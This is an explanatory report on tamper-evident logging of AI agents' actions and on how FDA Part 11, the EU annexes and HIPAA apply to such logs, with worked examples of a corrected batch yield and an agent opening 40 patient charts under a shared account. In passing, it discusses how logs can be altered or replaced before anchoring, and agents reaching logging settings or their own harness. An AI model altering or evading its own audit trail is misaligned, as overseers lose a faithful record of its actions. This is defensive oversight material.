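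Anyone with access to the service can list everything a company has registered, so they can see whether it registered two versions of its log under its own name. A timestamp authority wouldn't reveal this. But Birkholz and colleagues warn that companies can register false statements or leave some statements out, and they advise reviewers not to accept statements without a receipt. They wrote the standard with software supply chains in mind, so a company that uses it for agents still has to decide what to register and how often.

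### The Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and a blockchain, which is a ledger kept by many independent computers so that no single company can rewrite it. For each action, the software records the proposed tool call, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It also records the sources the agent used, the software versions and any delegation from another agent, but not the model's reasoning.

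The recorder groups records into batches, of 100 in the main tests, and builds a Merkle tree for each. It then links the root of batch t, Mₜ, to the previous batch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

The blockchain stores only the 32-byte value Rₜ and a pointer to the previous value. If someone removes a whole batch, the next batch no longer links to the one before it.

To test each layer, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 records at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine positions but missed those at the final record, as in the five-record example. With Merkle trees, the software detected them at all ten. But each batch holds 100 records, so all 10,000 records in the test belonged to finished batches. In a running system, up to 99 of the newest records would not yet be in one. The researchers also wrote ten alternative histories that branched off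 from the original log, with all the hashes correct. Only the version of the software with blockchain anchors detected these, and it detected all ten.

The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds per record, compared with 20 for a plain JSON log, and each record used 512 bytes instead of 272. Closing a batch took about 30 milliseconds because the software also had to prepare a blockchain transaction. Nearly all the data was synthetic, and the only real test used 38 actions by a coding agent. The researchers say completeness is not a goal. They guarantee the integrity of recorded events, "not that all events reach the recorder".

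### When a blockchain is worth using

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is the only anchor that disputing parties don't have to agree on in advance. They base this on reasoning about trust, as their experiments included no timestamp authority or transparency service for comparison. For internal audit, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. For two parties with an agreed auditor, they say a timestamp authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler. They consider a blockchain worthwhile when the parties have no neutral intermediary that they all accept.

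The refund dispute among the customer, the booking agency and the airline could be such a case, if their agents had never dealt with each other before. A company that answers to a known regulator and audit firm can agree on an authority beforehand, so a blockchain adds little. Its main remaining benefit is that the anchor doesn't depend on one outside firm staying honest and in business.

Some prior agreement is necessary even with a blockchain, because the reviewer has to learn from another source which account belongs to the company. A second, undisclosed account could hold another version of the log. The reviewer also needs the records themselves, because the blockchain holds only hashes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* points out that a compromised system can replace the real record with a harmless one before recording the hash on the blockchain.

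### Write-once storage

An anchor can reveal that records were deleted but cannot restore them. Schneier and Kelsey note that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that preventing it takes hardware such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. Write-once storage keeps whatever reached it, so it is a good defence against an intruder or an agent that can change ordinary files.

An outsider cannot tell from a write-once disk alone whether it is the original, because a company with the signing key can write a revised log to a new disk and present that one. Crosby and Wallach also note that the security of commercial write-only devices depends on the device working correctly. An outside party can guard against a substituted disk by holding the original disks or a hash of each disk's contents.

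### Between an action and the next anchor

If the travel agency anchors its log after record 3, it can still delete or rewrite records 4 and 5 until the next anchor. If the keys change after every record, a thief could delete those two records but not alter them.

More frequent anchors shorten this window but cost more. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated what it would cost to anchor 100,000 records on Ethereum, a public blockchain, or on a layer-2 network, which handles transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum in bulk. They measured the computing work on a test network and assumed prices for it.

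| Records per anchor | Window at one record per second | Cost on a layer-2 network | Cost on Ethereum itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

Agents don't work at a steady rate. If an agent takes 40 actions in the evening and then stops, a rule of one anchor per 100 records leaves all 40 exposed until the agent resumes work, so the company should also anchor on a timer. An operator could deliberately delay an anchor to gain time to change records, so someone outside the company has to watch for late anchors.

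Schneier and Kelsey base the interval on how often break-ins are expected, so a machine that intruders might take over once a minute should send out its log at least once a minute. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* bases it on the stakes, with routine messages anchored in periodic batches and events such as data transfers and privilege changes anchored immediately. Under that rule, the travel agency would anchor each purchase immediately and leave flight searches for the next batch. Even an immediate anchor leaves a short window for undetected tampering, because it takes effect only when the blockchain confirms it.

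## What does FDA 21 CFR Part 11 require when software makes the entry?

Part 11, which took effect in 1997, sets the conditions under which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts electronic records in place of paper and electronic signatures in place of handwritten ones. It refers to "operators" and "individuals" and does not mention AI agents, hash chains or anchors. No FDA rule addresses agents, so a drug company whose agent edits a batch record (the account of how the company made one lot of a drug) has to work out for itself how Part 11's wording applies.

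### When Part 11 applies

A company's duty to keep a particular record comes not from Part 11 but from a predicate rule, which is another law or regulation that FDA enforces. For drug manufacturers, the main predicate rules are the current good manufacturing practice (CGMP) regulations. Among other things, they require a company to keep a complete record of each batch and to have its quality unit, the people who approve or reject its drugs, review that record.

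FDA's guidance *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003) interprets the regulation's scope narrowly. Part 11 applies to a required record if the company keeps it in electronic form instead of on paper, or keeps both but relies on the electronic version for regulated work. It generally does not apply when a company prints its batch records and works from the printouts. That exception is little help to a company that uses an agent, because the agent reads and edits the electronic version. Part 11 also covers electronic documents that a company submits to FDA, and electronic signatures that replace signatures required by a predicate rule.

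Part 11 does not apply to a record unless a predicate rule requires that record. It would usually not cover an agent's messages about next week's shifts, but it probably would cover the agent's log of changes to a batch record, because FDA's guidance *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) includes audit trails in the information that a company should keep with its data. Under the same guidance, an email that authorises the release of a batch is a CGMP record that FDA may review. A similar message from an agent could be one too.

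### The audit-trail clause, phrase by phrase

Section 11.10(e) contains the audit-trail requirement, and its current wording is in *Controls for closed systems* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. In a closed system, the people responsible for the records control who has access.

The clause calls for "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails", but Part 11 does not define "secure". FDA's *Electronic Systems, Electronic Records, and Electronic Signatures in Clinical Investigations* (2024) concerns clinical trials but interprets the same clause, and it recommends protecting audit trails so that nobody can modify them or switch them off. The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) lists disabled audit trails among the findings in FDA warning letters since 2014. An agent that edits batch records should therefore have no access to the logging settings. This is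 consistent with FDA's advice on human administrators, which is to give the right to alter files and settings only to people who are not responsible for the content of the records.

A signed hash chain is one way to secure an audit trail, and a company may choose another. Buta, in *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*, concedes that 11.10(e) does not explicitly require hash chains, but argues that an ordinary log table is not secure because a database administrator can change a row without leaving a trace. Buta recommends chaining the rows and says that the company can then "mathematically prove" that nobody has changed anything. This claim is too strong for an unsigned chain, which the same administrator could recompute. Buta describes a daily signature or anchor as a further step that most regulated systems don't yet have to take.

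When a company adds a chain to an existing system, Buta advises against computing hashes for the old rows, since whoever runs the migration can generate any values they like. It is better to document the date the chain begins.

"Computer-generated" means that software produces the trail. The clause also says that the trail must "independently record" what the operator did, which most naturally means that the operator doesn't write the entries. If the agent takes the operator's place, something other than the model has to write them, such as the harness or, better, the database that holds the batch record. On this reading, a model's summary of its own edits would be computer-generated but not independent. FDA has not said how separate the model and the recorder must be, but a harness that the agent can modify by running commands would be hard to defend as independent.

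FDA recommends that only system administrators be able to change the clock used for time stamps and that the company document any change. The 2018 guidance also recommends that laboratory software save results after each step of an analysis instead of at the end of a series, because the CGMP regulations require companies to document work as they perform it. An agent that collects a dozen corrections and writes them all when its run ends would also be documenting its work too late.

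The trail has to cover "operator entries and actions" that create, modify or delete records. Part 11 does not define "operator". It would be risky for a company to argue that an agent isn't one and leave its edits out of the trail, because FDA defines an audit trail as a record from which someone can reconstruct how an electronic record was created, modified or deleted. That definition does not depend on who made the change.

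FDA says that an audit trail need not record each keystroke, only deliberate actions such as saving or submitting. For an agent, the closest equivalent is a tool call that writes to the record, and text that the model drafts and discards would not need an entry. If a system checks submitted data and prompts the user to correct it, the trail should include the original entry, the prompt and the correction. For example, if an agent submits a yield of 991%, the system rejects it as out of range, and the agent then submits 99.1%, the trail should show both attempts. Section 11.10(e) does not cover actions that only read a record.

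Changes to a record "shall not obscure previously recorded information", so the old value must remain available. The company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record itself and let FDA review and copy it. For batch records, the CGMP regulations set a minimum of one year after the batch's expiry date, so a copy of the logs that a model provider keeps for only 30 days is not enough. FDA recommends a format that reviewers can search and sort.

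### What FDA enforces

In 2003 FDA announced that it did not intend to enforce Part 11's own requirements on validation, audit trails, record retention and copying while it re-examined the regulation. It expected to revise Part 11 afterwards, but the wording of section 11.10 had not changed as of June 2026. The 2024 guidance repeats this policy but also lists what an audit trail "must" contain.

Drug manufacturers still need audit trails in practice because FDA enforces the predicate rules, and the 2018 guidance bases most of its advice on those rules rather than on Part 11. The predicate rules require complete data, entries made at the time of the work, and changes only by authorised personnel. Without an audit trail, a company would find it hard to show that it had met these requirements after an agent changed a figure. The 2003 policy also keeps Part 11's rules on access, authority checks,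 accountability and electronic signatures in force.

### Validation, access and accountability

Section 11.10(a) requires companies to validate their systems for accuracy, reliability and "consistent intended performance", and for the ability to detect invalid or altered records. Signed records help with the last item, because a verifier can show an inspector whether anyone has altered the log. They don't help with the others, because an agent that miscalculates every yield can still produce a chain of records that passes verification.

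FDA also expects companies to validate each CGMP workflow, not just the computer system that runs it. In its example, a company that has tested its production management software as a whole would still need to check that the instructions the software generates for a particular drug contain the right calculations. Similarly, a company that used a language model to correct yields would have to test it on that task, even if the model did well on general benchmarks. The company could test it on old batch records, some with known errors and some with none.

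Language models can give different answers to the same question. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that this variation is not the main obstacle, since drug companies already validate laboratory tests that vary. A harder problem is that a vendor may change a hosted model without the customer noticing, so earlier test results no longer apply to the system in use. The company should at least record the model version with each change, although this helps only if the vendor updates the version label reliably.

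Sections 11.10(d) and (g) allow only authorised individuals to use the system or alter a record. An agent is not an individual in the ordinary sense, and no rule specifies what kind of account it should have. If the agent logs in as an employee, its edits will be recorded under the name of someone who didn't make them. FDA already objects to people sharing logins, because it makes it impossible to identify who acted. If the agent has its own account, the trail is accurate but doesn't identify an individual. The most defensible arrangement is a separate account that can change only the fields the agent needs, with a record of the employee responsible for each run.

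Section 11.10(j) requires written policies that hold individuals responsible for actions "initiated under their electronic signatures". This could cover a supervisor who signs an instruction that an agent then carries out, but FDA has not said so. A company can resolve this in its own policy by naming who is responsible for each agent.

### A yield changed from 98.2 to 99.1

Suppose a batch should produce 1,000 kilograms of a drug, and the company investigates any yield below 98.5%. An employee enters a yield of 98.2%, based on 982 kilograms. An agent compares the batch record with the weighing records, finds that the total left out a 9-kilogram drum, and changes the yield to 99.1%. The edit removes the reason for an investigation, so a reviewer will want to see exactly what the agent did.

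| What the trail should hold | In this example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The record and field | Batch 4417, final yield in percent | Needed to reconstruct the change |
| Old value | 98.2 | 11.10(e); listed in the 2024 guidance |
| New value | 99.1 | 11.10(e); listed in the 2024 guidance |
| Date and time of the change | 14 May 2026, 15:42 | 11.10(e) |
| Who made the change | The agent's account, its role and the employee responsible | The guidance asks for the individual; no rule covers an agent |
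| Reason | The total left out a 9 kg drum | Recommended in the 2024 guidance |
| Evidence for the reason | Number of the drum's weighing record | Not listed, but lets a reviewer check the reason |

The 2024 guidance applies to clinical trials, so a factory inspector would not cite it. But it is FDA's most detailed statement of what 11.10(e) requires. The 2018 guidance for manufacturers also mentions the user, the time and the justification for a change.

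A complete log of the agent's tool calls could still lack the old value. The call that makes the correction contains a batch number and the new figure, 99.1, but not the old figure, 98.2, which the employee typed directly into the batch system. The harness could read the field just before the change, but it would record the wrong old value if someone else edited the field between the read and the change. The batch system's database can avoid this by saving the old and new values in the same operation as the change.

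If a record contains only hashes and the batch system has overwritten the old figure, an inspector can see that a value changed but not what it was. The record might hold the hashes of 98.2 and 99.1, for example, but no readable copy of the old figure exists. The clause on obscured information is meant to prevent this, and section 11.10(b) also calls for copies in human-readable form.

If the software hashed only the yield, someone might be able to recover the figure by hashing all 1,001 possible values from 0.0 to 100.0 with one decimal place, which a computer can do in an instant. Guessing would not work if the software hashed the yield together with a random value or a long text that has since been lost. Even where guessing works, a company could not reasonably tell an inspector to reconstruct its records this way.

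Hashes are useful alongside a readable trail. The batch system can keep both figures, while the signed action record holds a hash of that entry, which can be used to check whether anyone has changed the entry since. For yields, it is simpler to put both figures in the signed record as text, since they contain no personal data. Kao's fixed-length record could not serve as the audit trail on its own because it holds only hashes and a signature.

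### Electronic signatures

Alice, the approver named in Sahu's second sample record, signed nothing herself, so that record is not her electronic signature under Part 11.

Section 11.3 of Part 11, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, defines an electronic signature as computer data that an individual executes, adopts or authorises as the legally binding equivalent of a handwritten signature. It defines a digital signature as an electronic signature that uses cryptography. The cryptographic signature on an agent's record therefore doesn't qualify as either unless an individual has adopted it as their own.

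Sections 11.100 and 11.200 make it very difficult for alice to adopt the agent's key as her signature. Section 11.100 requires each electronic signature to be unique to one individual and forbids anyone else to reuse it. Under section 11.200, a signature without biometrics needs at least two components, such as a user name and a password, and only its owner may use it. The company must also set up its system so that at least two people would have to cooperate to misuse a signature, but an agent with alice's credentials could sign by itself.

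When Alice signs several records in one session, the same section requires her to enter both components for the first signature. For each later signature she may enter only one, provided that only she can use it. So she can't log in each morning and let the agent approve records for the rest of the day.

Section 11.50 requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship. If Alice approved the new yield, the record would have to show that her signature meant approval, but the signature on an agent's record has no such meaning.

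Section 11.70 requires the company to link each signature to its record so that nobody can remove it and attach it to another record by ordinary means. Hashes help with this. If the system stores a hash of the version that alice approved, and the agent changes the yield again an hour later, the new version's hash will not match the stored one, so a reviewer can tell that her approval does not cover the latest figure.

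Part 11 does not require an electronic signature on every change. The predicate rules, here the CGMP regulations, determine where a signature is necessary, and an ordinary audit trail entry does not need one. The agent can therefore correct the yield without signing on anyone's behalf, as long as a person signs wherever those regulations require it.

### What a person still has to do

The CGMP regulations require companies to check their computers' output for accuracy, and they require a person to verify a yield that automated equipment has calculated. In the example, that person would find the weighing record for the missing drum, confirm the 9 kilograms and repeat the calculation.

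The quality unit then has to review the batch record, including its audit trail, before releasing the batch. FDA compares reviewing the trail to looking at crossed-out entries on paper. Where the regulations set a schedule for reviewing the data, such as after each significant manufacturing step, the same schedule applies to the trail. For other data, the company sets the trail's review schedule based on risk.

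If an agent makes hundreds of small corrections a day, reviewers may have more entries than they can read carefully and may start approving them without looking. Alston & Bird note that FDA has already cited companies for batch records signed by people who had not done the review. No FDA rule forbids using a second agent to sort the entries and flag unusual ones. But the guidance assigns the review to "personnel", so a company would have little support for replacing the reviewer with software.

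### FDA's first warning letter about AI agents

FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter published in April 2026 to a small manufacturer of homeopathic drugs in Michigan, deals directly with AI agents. The owner had told inspectors that the company used AI agents to create drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which are the templates for its batch records. When inspectors pointed out that the company had not validated its manufacturing process before distributing drugs, the owner replied that the agent had never said this was required.

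FDA treated the failure to review the documents as a violation of section 211.22(c), a CGMP rule on the quality unit's duties. If the company resumes production, "an authorized human representative" of its quality unit must review and clear any agent output or recommendation that the company uses for CGMP work. According to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), the citation was FDA's first against a manufacturer for improper reliance on AI under the CGMP rules. Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) explains that earlier letters about AI dealt with whether a product was a medical device.

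The letter is good evidence that FDA will hold the quality unit responsible for what an agent produces. Read literally, its demand for human clearance would also cover a corrected yield. But the letter is addressed to one company, which had also released drugs without microbiological tests and had insects in its facility. The company's agents drafted documents, and nothing in the letter suggests that they changed live production records. The letter does not cite Part 11, discuss audit trails or give guidance on how to log an agent's work.

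FDA's draft guidance from January 2025 addresses AI more generally. As Drapeau describes it, FDA proposes a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for a defined use, instead of validating the model itself. The assessment could help a company decide whether an agent is fit to correct yields, but it would not replace the audit trail.

### The EU's Annexes 11 and 22

Companies that sell medicines in the European Union also have to follow the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), even if their factories are elsewhere. Annex 11 of those guidelines covers computerised systems and has applied in its present form since 2011. Under it, companies should document the reason for any change to GMP-relevant data, which Part 11 does not expressly require. In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft revision of the annex. Maruccia's *EU GMP Annex 11 Ch.4 & Annex 22*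 describes the draft as a 19-page standard replacing a 5-page guideline. The Commission announced a consultation on the draft in *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, and that consultation has closed.

The same consultation covered a new draft annex on AI, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, from EU inspectors and an international association of medicines inspectorates. It covers only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, companies should not use large language models in critical applications, which are those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In other applications, qualified staff must take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

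An agent that runs on a language model falls under the exclusion, although the draft never uses the word "agent". Changing a yield in a batch record directly affects data integrity, so under the draft an agent should not make the correction, however good its audit trail. The draft is less clear on whether the agent could suggest the new figure for an employee to check and enter. Its provisions for models that support a human decision cover only the fixed, predictable models within the draft's scope.

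Regulators may drop the exclusion. ISPE, a professional society for pharmaceutical engineering, asked them to allow language models in critical applications if companies evaluate the models rigorously and justify the risk. The European Medicines Agency held a workshop on the subject in June and July 2026. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions for experts, including whether safeguards adequately protect data integrity and auditability, and whether some decisions are too critical for language models under any combination of safeguards and human oversight.

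Regulators have finished reviewing the comments on Annex 22, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*. Drapeau reports that no final version had appeared by 11 August 2026 and that the regulators planned to send one to the Commission in the last quarter of the year. Until one is published, a company that exports to the EU would be safest keeping language-model agents out of its batch records for the EU, even if it can justify using them under the U.S. rules.

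## What does HIPAA require when an agent reads patient data?

Part 11's audit-trail clause does not cover actions that only read a record. Under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, reading often matters most, because a patient can be harmed when someone sees a chart they had no reason to open. HIPAA's Security Rule protects electronic protected health information (ePHI), which is broadly any electronic health information that can be tied to a patient. The rule defines access to include the ability to read data, so it applies to an agent that opens a chart without changing it.

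The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted the Security Rule in 2003, and its Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces it. The rule mentions software but not AI agents.

### Who has to comply

HIPAA applies to covered entities and their business associates. Covered entities are health plans, clearinghouses that convert billing data between formats, and providers that send transactions such as insurance claims electronically. Under the eCFR's definition, a business associate is a person or company outside the covered entity's workforce that creates, receives, maintains or transmits protected health information on the covered entity's behalf, for example to process claims or analyse data.

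A vendor that hosts an agent and receives charts from a hospital is normally a business associate. If the vendor sends the text of those charts to another company's language model, that company is a subcontractor. Such subcontractors are also business associates, according to HHS commentary reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*. A vendor that only sells software for the hospital to run on its own servers, and never sees patient data, usually isn't a business associate.

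The eCFR's *Part 164—Security and Privacy* requires a hospital to obtain "satisfactory assurances" that a vendor will protect ePHI before the vendor handles it. The hospital doesn't have to obtain them from the vendor's subcontractors. One question about a patient can leave log entries at three companies when the hospital has a contract with only one of them, so that contract should specify which logs each company keeps and how quickly the hospital can get them.

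An agent is neither a business associate nor a member of the workforce. Bricker's *HIPAA Regulations* gives the definition of workforce as employees, volunteers, trainees and other persons under the organisation's direct control. The rule's training and sanctions provisions can therefore apply to the people who set up and use an agent, but not to the agent.

### What the Security Rule requires of a log

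The main provision is the audit-controls standard, section 164.312(b) in the eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*. It requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in information systems that contain or use ePHI. A hospital's health record system contains ePHI, and the harness uses it when passing chart text to the model, so a hospital that logs activity only in its record system still needs to log activity in the harness.

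The standard doesn't specify which fields a log should have, or any log format, hash or signature. Companies may use any measures that reasonably and appropriately meet the rule's standards, taking into account their size, their technical systems, the cost and the risk to patient data. A signed hash chain is one way to do this, but HIPAA doesn't require signed action records. For a small clinic, an ordinary database log that few people can alter may be enough.

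The rule marks some of its detailed specifications as "addressable", so a company must assess whether each of these measures is reasonable and appropriate in its environment. If a measure isn't, the company must document why and adopt an equivalent alternative where that is reasonable. Audit controls are a standard, not an addressable specification, so a company must log activity, though it can choose how.

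Section 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D) also requires companies to have procedures to "regularly review" records of system activity, such as audit logs, access reports and reports that track security incidents, but the rule sets no interval. Its definition of a security incident includes attempted as well as successful unauthorised access, which is a reason to log the requests that an agent's access policy refused.

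Section 164.312(c) requires companies to protect ePHI from improper alteration or destruction. It also has an addressable specification for electronic mechanisms that confirm nobody has altered the data without authority. These provisions cover a log only if it contains patient data, which a company can partly avoid by design, so they are not a general requirement for tamper-evident logs. A signed record that an agent viewed a chart does not show that the chart is unchanged unless the record includes a hash of the chart.

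Section 164.312(d) requires a company to verify that a person or entity seeking access to ePHI is who or what they claim to be. The check must happen before the chart opens, so a signature on a record written afterwards can't satisfy it. When an agent connects, the record system typically checks the harness's credential, which identifies the program that sent the request but not the clinician who asked the question. The hospital has to verify the clinician separately, usually when the clinician logs in to the application that runs the agent.

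### Forty charts and one shared account

Suppose a hospital runs an agent that answers clinicians' questions about their patients. The agent connects to the record system through a service account (a login for software) named `svc-assist`. A nightly billing program and two other agents use the same account.

At 10:14 a.m., Dr. Lee asks an AI agent which of her patients on the blood thinner warfarin are overdue for a blood test. The agent runs a search, opens 40 charts in under a minute and replies with six names. The record system logs 40 entries, each with a time, a patient number, the word "view" and the account name `svc-assist`.

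Two of the 40 patients have never seen Dr. Lee. One of them works at the hospital and later complains that someone has been looking at her chart. A reviewer finds the entry from 10:14, but it doesn't identify a clinician, an agent or a reason.

| What the reviewer needs to know | Log with the shared account | Log with separate identities |
|---|---|---|
| What opened the chart? | `svc-assist`, which could be any of four programs | The warfarin agent's own account |
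| On whose behalf? | Not shown | Dr. Lee |
| As part of which request? | Not shown | Request 7731, the same number on all 40 entries |
| Which other charts did that request open? | Unclear if other programs were active at the time | The other 39 |
| Was there a good reason to open this chart? | Not shown | Not shown, but the reviewer can now check the question and the search |

The reviewer could try to fill the gaps by matching times against the harness's session log. That might work when few clinicians are using agents. But if three used them in the same minute, their chart views would all appear under one account name, and the reviewer might never be able to separate them.

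Section 164.312(a)(2)(i) requires companies to assign "a unique name and/or number for identifying and tracking user identity". The commentary in Bricker's *HIPAA Security Regulations* shows that HHS made this specification required but left encryption addressable, so a company can't argue that unique identifiers are unreasonable in its environment.

The agent needs its own unique identifier if it is a user, which the rule defines as "a person or entity with authorized access". Section 164.312(a)(1) requires companies to limit access to "persons or software programs" with access rights, so a program can have authorised access and may count as an entity. But the section lists software separately from persons, and elsewhere in the rule "entity" mostly means an organisation.

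The shared account is hard to defend whether or not the agent counts as a user. If it does, it needs an identifier that it doesn't share with the billing program. If it doesn't, the user is Dr. Lee, and the hospital has no way to track her identity through these 40 entries. The safest course is to give the agent its own account and record the clinician's identifier on every entry. The hospital's record system may need a new field for this.

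Signed action records can help here, but they don't replace the record system's log. The harness has Dr. Lee's identity and her question, and it can sign a record for each chart it requests. The record system logs the charts it actually opened, and the harness doesn't control that log. If the harness has 38 signed records for request 7731 and the record system has 40 entries, the reviewer knows that two are missing from the harness's records.

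Separate identities also make routine review easier. Hospitals often look for snooping by flagging employees who open unusually many charts. An agent that answers 100 such questions a day opens 4,000 charts, so this rule would flag it constantly, and staff would be tempted to exclude its account from review. If the entries have request numbers, software can compare the charts opened for each request with the list of the clinician's patients. In the example, that comparison would have found the two extra charts even if nobody had complained.

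### What happened when nobody read the logs

In 2017 Memorial Healthcare System, a hospital operator in Florida, paid $5.5 million to settle potential HIPAA violations. OCR found that someone had used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office to view patient data every day from April 2011 to April 2012, affecting about 80,000 people. Memorial had access policies, but according to OCR, it did not regularly review records of activity by its own users or by those at affiliated practices, even though its risk analyses had identified this danger for several years.

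A shared agent account poses much the same problem because the login is valid and each view looks ordinary. OCR's complaint against Memorial was that nobody examined the records, not that someone had altered them, so signatures would not have helped.

In 2024, Montefiore Medical Center in New York agreed to pay $4.75 million. An employee had stolen the data of 12,517 patients in 2013 and sold it to an identity theft ring, and the hospital discovered the theft only after police contacted it in 2015. OCR cited failures to monitor, record and examine activity in the hospital's systems, and to analyse risks properly.

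Neither case involved AI, but both settlements show that OCR treats reviewing a log as a duty separate from keeping one. Both also covered failings other than log review, so the amounts don't show what OCR would seek for a missing audit control alone.

### What a patient can ask for

The Privacy Rule, which governs how organisations may use and share health information, gives patients the right to ask for an accounting of disclosures for the previous six years. A disclosure is a release of information outside the organisation that holds it. For each one, the accounting generally has to give the date, the recipient, a short description of the information and the purpose.

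The exceptions exempt most of what an agent does from the accounting. GPO's *§ 164.528 Accounting of disclosures of protected health information* (2020) excludes disclosures for treatment, payment and health care operations, a broad term for running a hospital or health plan. It also excludes disclosures to the patient and, according to HHS's *Right to an Accounting of Disclosures*, permitted incidental disclosures.

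Dr. Lee's question and the agent's access to the charts would therefore not appear in any accounting, even one requested by the employee who complained. When the agent viewed the charts, it was using data inside the hospital for treatment. If the hospital's vendor processed the charts, that disclosure would normally fall under the same exception.

HHS also states that the Privacy Rule doesn't require covered entities to document information they use or disclose for treatment, payment or operations. But the Security Rule's audit controls apply to activity in any system with ePHI, whatever the purpose, so the hospital still has to record the agent's 40 chart views for its own reviewers.

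Some actions by agents belong in an accounting of disclosures. If an agent reports a case of measles to a health department, the hospital has to be able to list that disclosure. The same is true if the agent emails a chart to the wrong person, because the exceptions don't cover disclosures that the rules forbid. A log of these actions needs to record the recipient and purpose in readable form, or at least link to another record that does.

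### Does HIPAA require six years of audit logs?

Section 164.316(b)(2) of the HIPAA Security Rule requires a company to keep its written security policies and procedures for six years, along with the written record of any action, activity or assessment that the rule requires it to document (eCFR, *§ 164.316 Policies and procedures and documentation requirements*). The six years run from the date the company created the document or the date it was last in effect, whichever is later. Many compliance guides state that companies must keep HIPAA audit logs for six years. That number comes from this section, but the section's wording is narrower.

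Audit logs are not on that list. Section 164.312(b) requires a company to record activity but doesn't use the word "document" or set a retention period. The compliance profile by Gomes Marques nevertheless cites section 164.316(b)(2) as the basis for keeping signed action records for six years, which in effect extends the period to logs by analogy.

On the more natural reading, the hospital must keep its log-review procedure and its incident reports for six years, but can decide how long to keep the 40 entries about warfarin patients. The rule uses "document" elsewhere when it requires a written account, as in section 164.308(a)(6), which requires companies to document security incidents and their outcomes. Someone could still reasonably argue that the six-year requirement covers the entries too, because a log is a written record of activity, and so a duty to record activity is a duty to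 document it.

A hospital might still choose to keep at least some logs for six years. An accounting of disclosures goes back that far, so the hospital needs the underlying data for any disclosure it must include. HHS can also seek civil penalties for up to six years after a violation, and a hospital without logs from the period may struggle to defend itself. If log entries support an incident report, it makes sense to keep them with the report.

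A very short retention period for logs could conflict with the duty to review them. A hospital that reviews agent activity every quarter needs to keep its logs at least until each review. The company should set a period long enough for its own reviews and investigations, write it into its policy, and keep the policy itself for the six years the rule requires.

### The 2025 amendments that HHS never finalised

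HHS proposed a major revision of the Security Rule in January 2025 but has not finalized it, so the common claim that amendments in 2025 made full logging of access mandatory is wrong. The revision would replace the short audit-controls standard with detailed requirements, including one to record activity in relevant systems in real time. It would also largely abolish the distinction between required and addressable specifications. *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey) lists further proposals, such as a compliance audit and penetration tests at least once every 12 months.

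HHS has not finalised any of the changes in its notice of proposed rulemaking (NPRM). It had planned to publish a final rule in May 2026, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS has moved the date to July 2027 and changed the rule's status from "final rule stage" to "long term actions". On 4 November 2026, the EHR Association, a trade group for makers of health record software, was still discussing the changes as proposals in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026).

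HHS proposed the update to the HIPAA Security Rule in January 2025 and once planned to issue the final version in May 2026. Incorrect accounts are easy to find. For example, daily.dev's *2026 HIPAA Security Rule Update* describes the rule as "finalized in January 2025 and enforceable from May 2026" and says that OCR has begun to cite it in settlements.

HHS published a final HIPAA rule on 19 November 2026 that takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a letter to Congress from the Government Accountability Office. The rule changes the Privacy Rule, mainly to make it easier to share information for coordinated care. It is separate from the security proposal, though the two could be confused.

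The final security rule may differ considerably from the proposal. The EHR Association's *The Security Snooze Button* (2026) reports that HHS received more than 4,700 comments, and many objected to the cost. HHS had estimated that an annual compliance audit would take two hours. The association estimated the total compliance work for a single developer of health record software at more than 12,700 hours, although its members would bear that cost and have an interest in a high figure. Davis Wright Tremaine expect HHS to finalise only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones.

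Under the proposal, most requirements would apply 180 days after a final rule takes effect. Even if HHS publishes the final rule in July 2027 and keeps that schedule, companies would have until about early 2028 to comply. Until then, the 2003 wording on audit controls remains the law. A hospital would still be unwise to log only some of the charts an agent opens, because it would struggle to examine the agent's activity without a full list.

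In the preamble to the proposal, HHS said it would expect a company's risk analysis to consider what ePHI an AI tool can access, who receives that data and who receives the tool's output. The passage concerns AI tools in general and doesn't cover how to set up an agent's account or log its actions. The current rule already requires an accurate and thorough risk analysis, so a hospital has good reason to answer those questions before giving an agent access.

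### Logs in certified health record software

A separate, voluntary HHS programme that certifies health record software sets more specific requirements for audit logs. Hospitals and doctors often need certified software to take part fully in Medicare payment programmes. In 2015 HHS adopted a certification criterion on "auditable events and tamper-resistance", section 170.315(d)(2). It requires the software to record actions on health information, to be unable to change, overwrite or delete the entries, and to detect whether someone has altered the log. The criterion doesn't prescribe hash chains or any other method of detection.

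If a hospital uses certified record software, that software's log of an agent's chart views may already be better protected than the harness's log, but it still won't identify the clinician behind a shared account. In December 2025, HHS proposed removing more than half of its certification criteria to reduce the burden on developers. A hospital that depends on tamper detection should therefore require it in the vendor contract instead of relying on the certificate.

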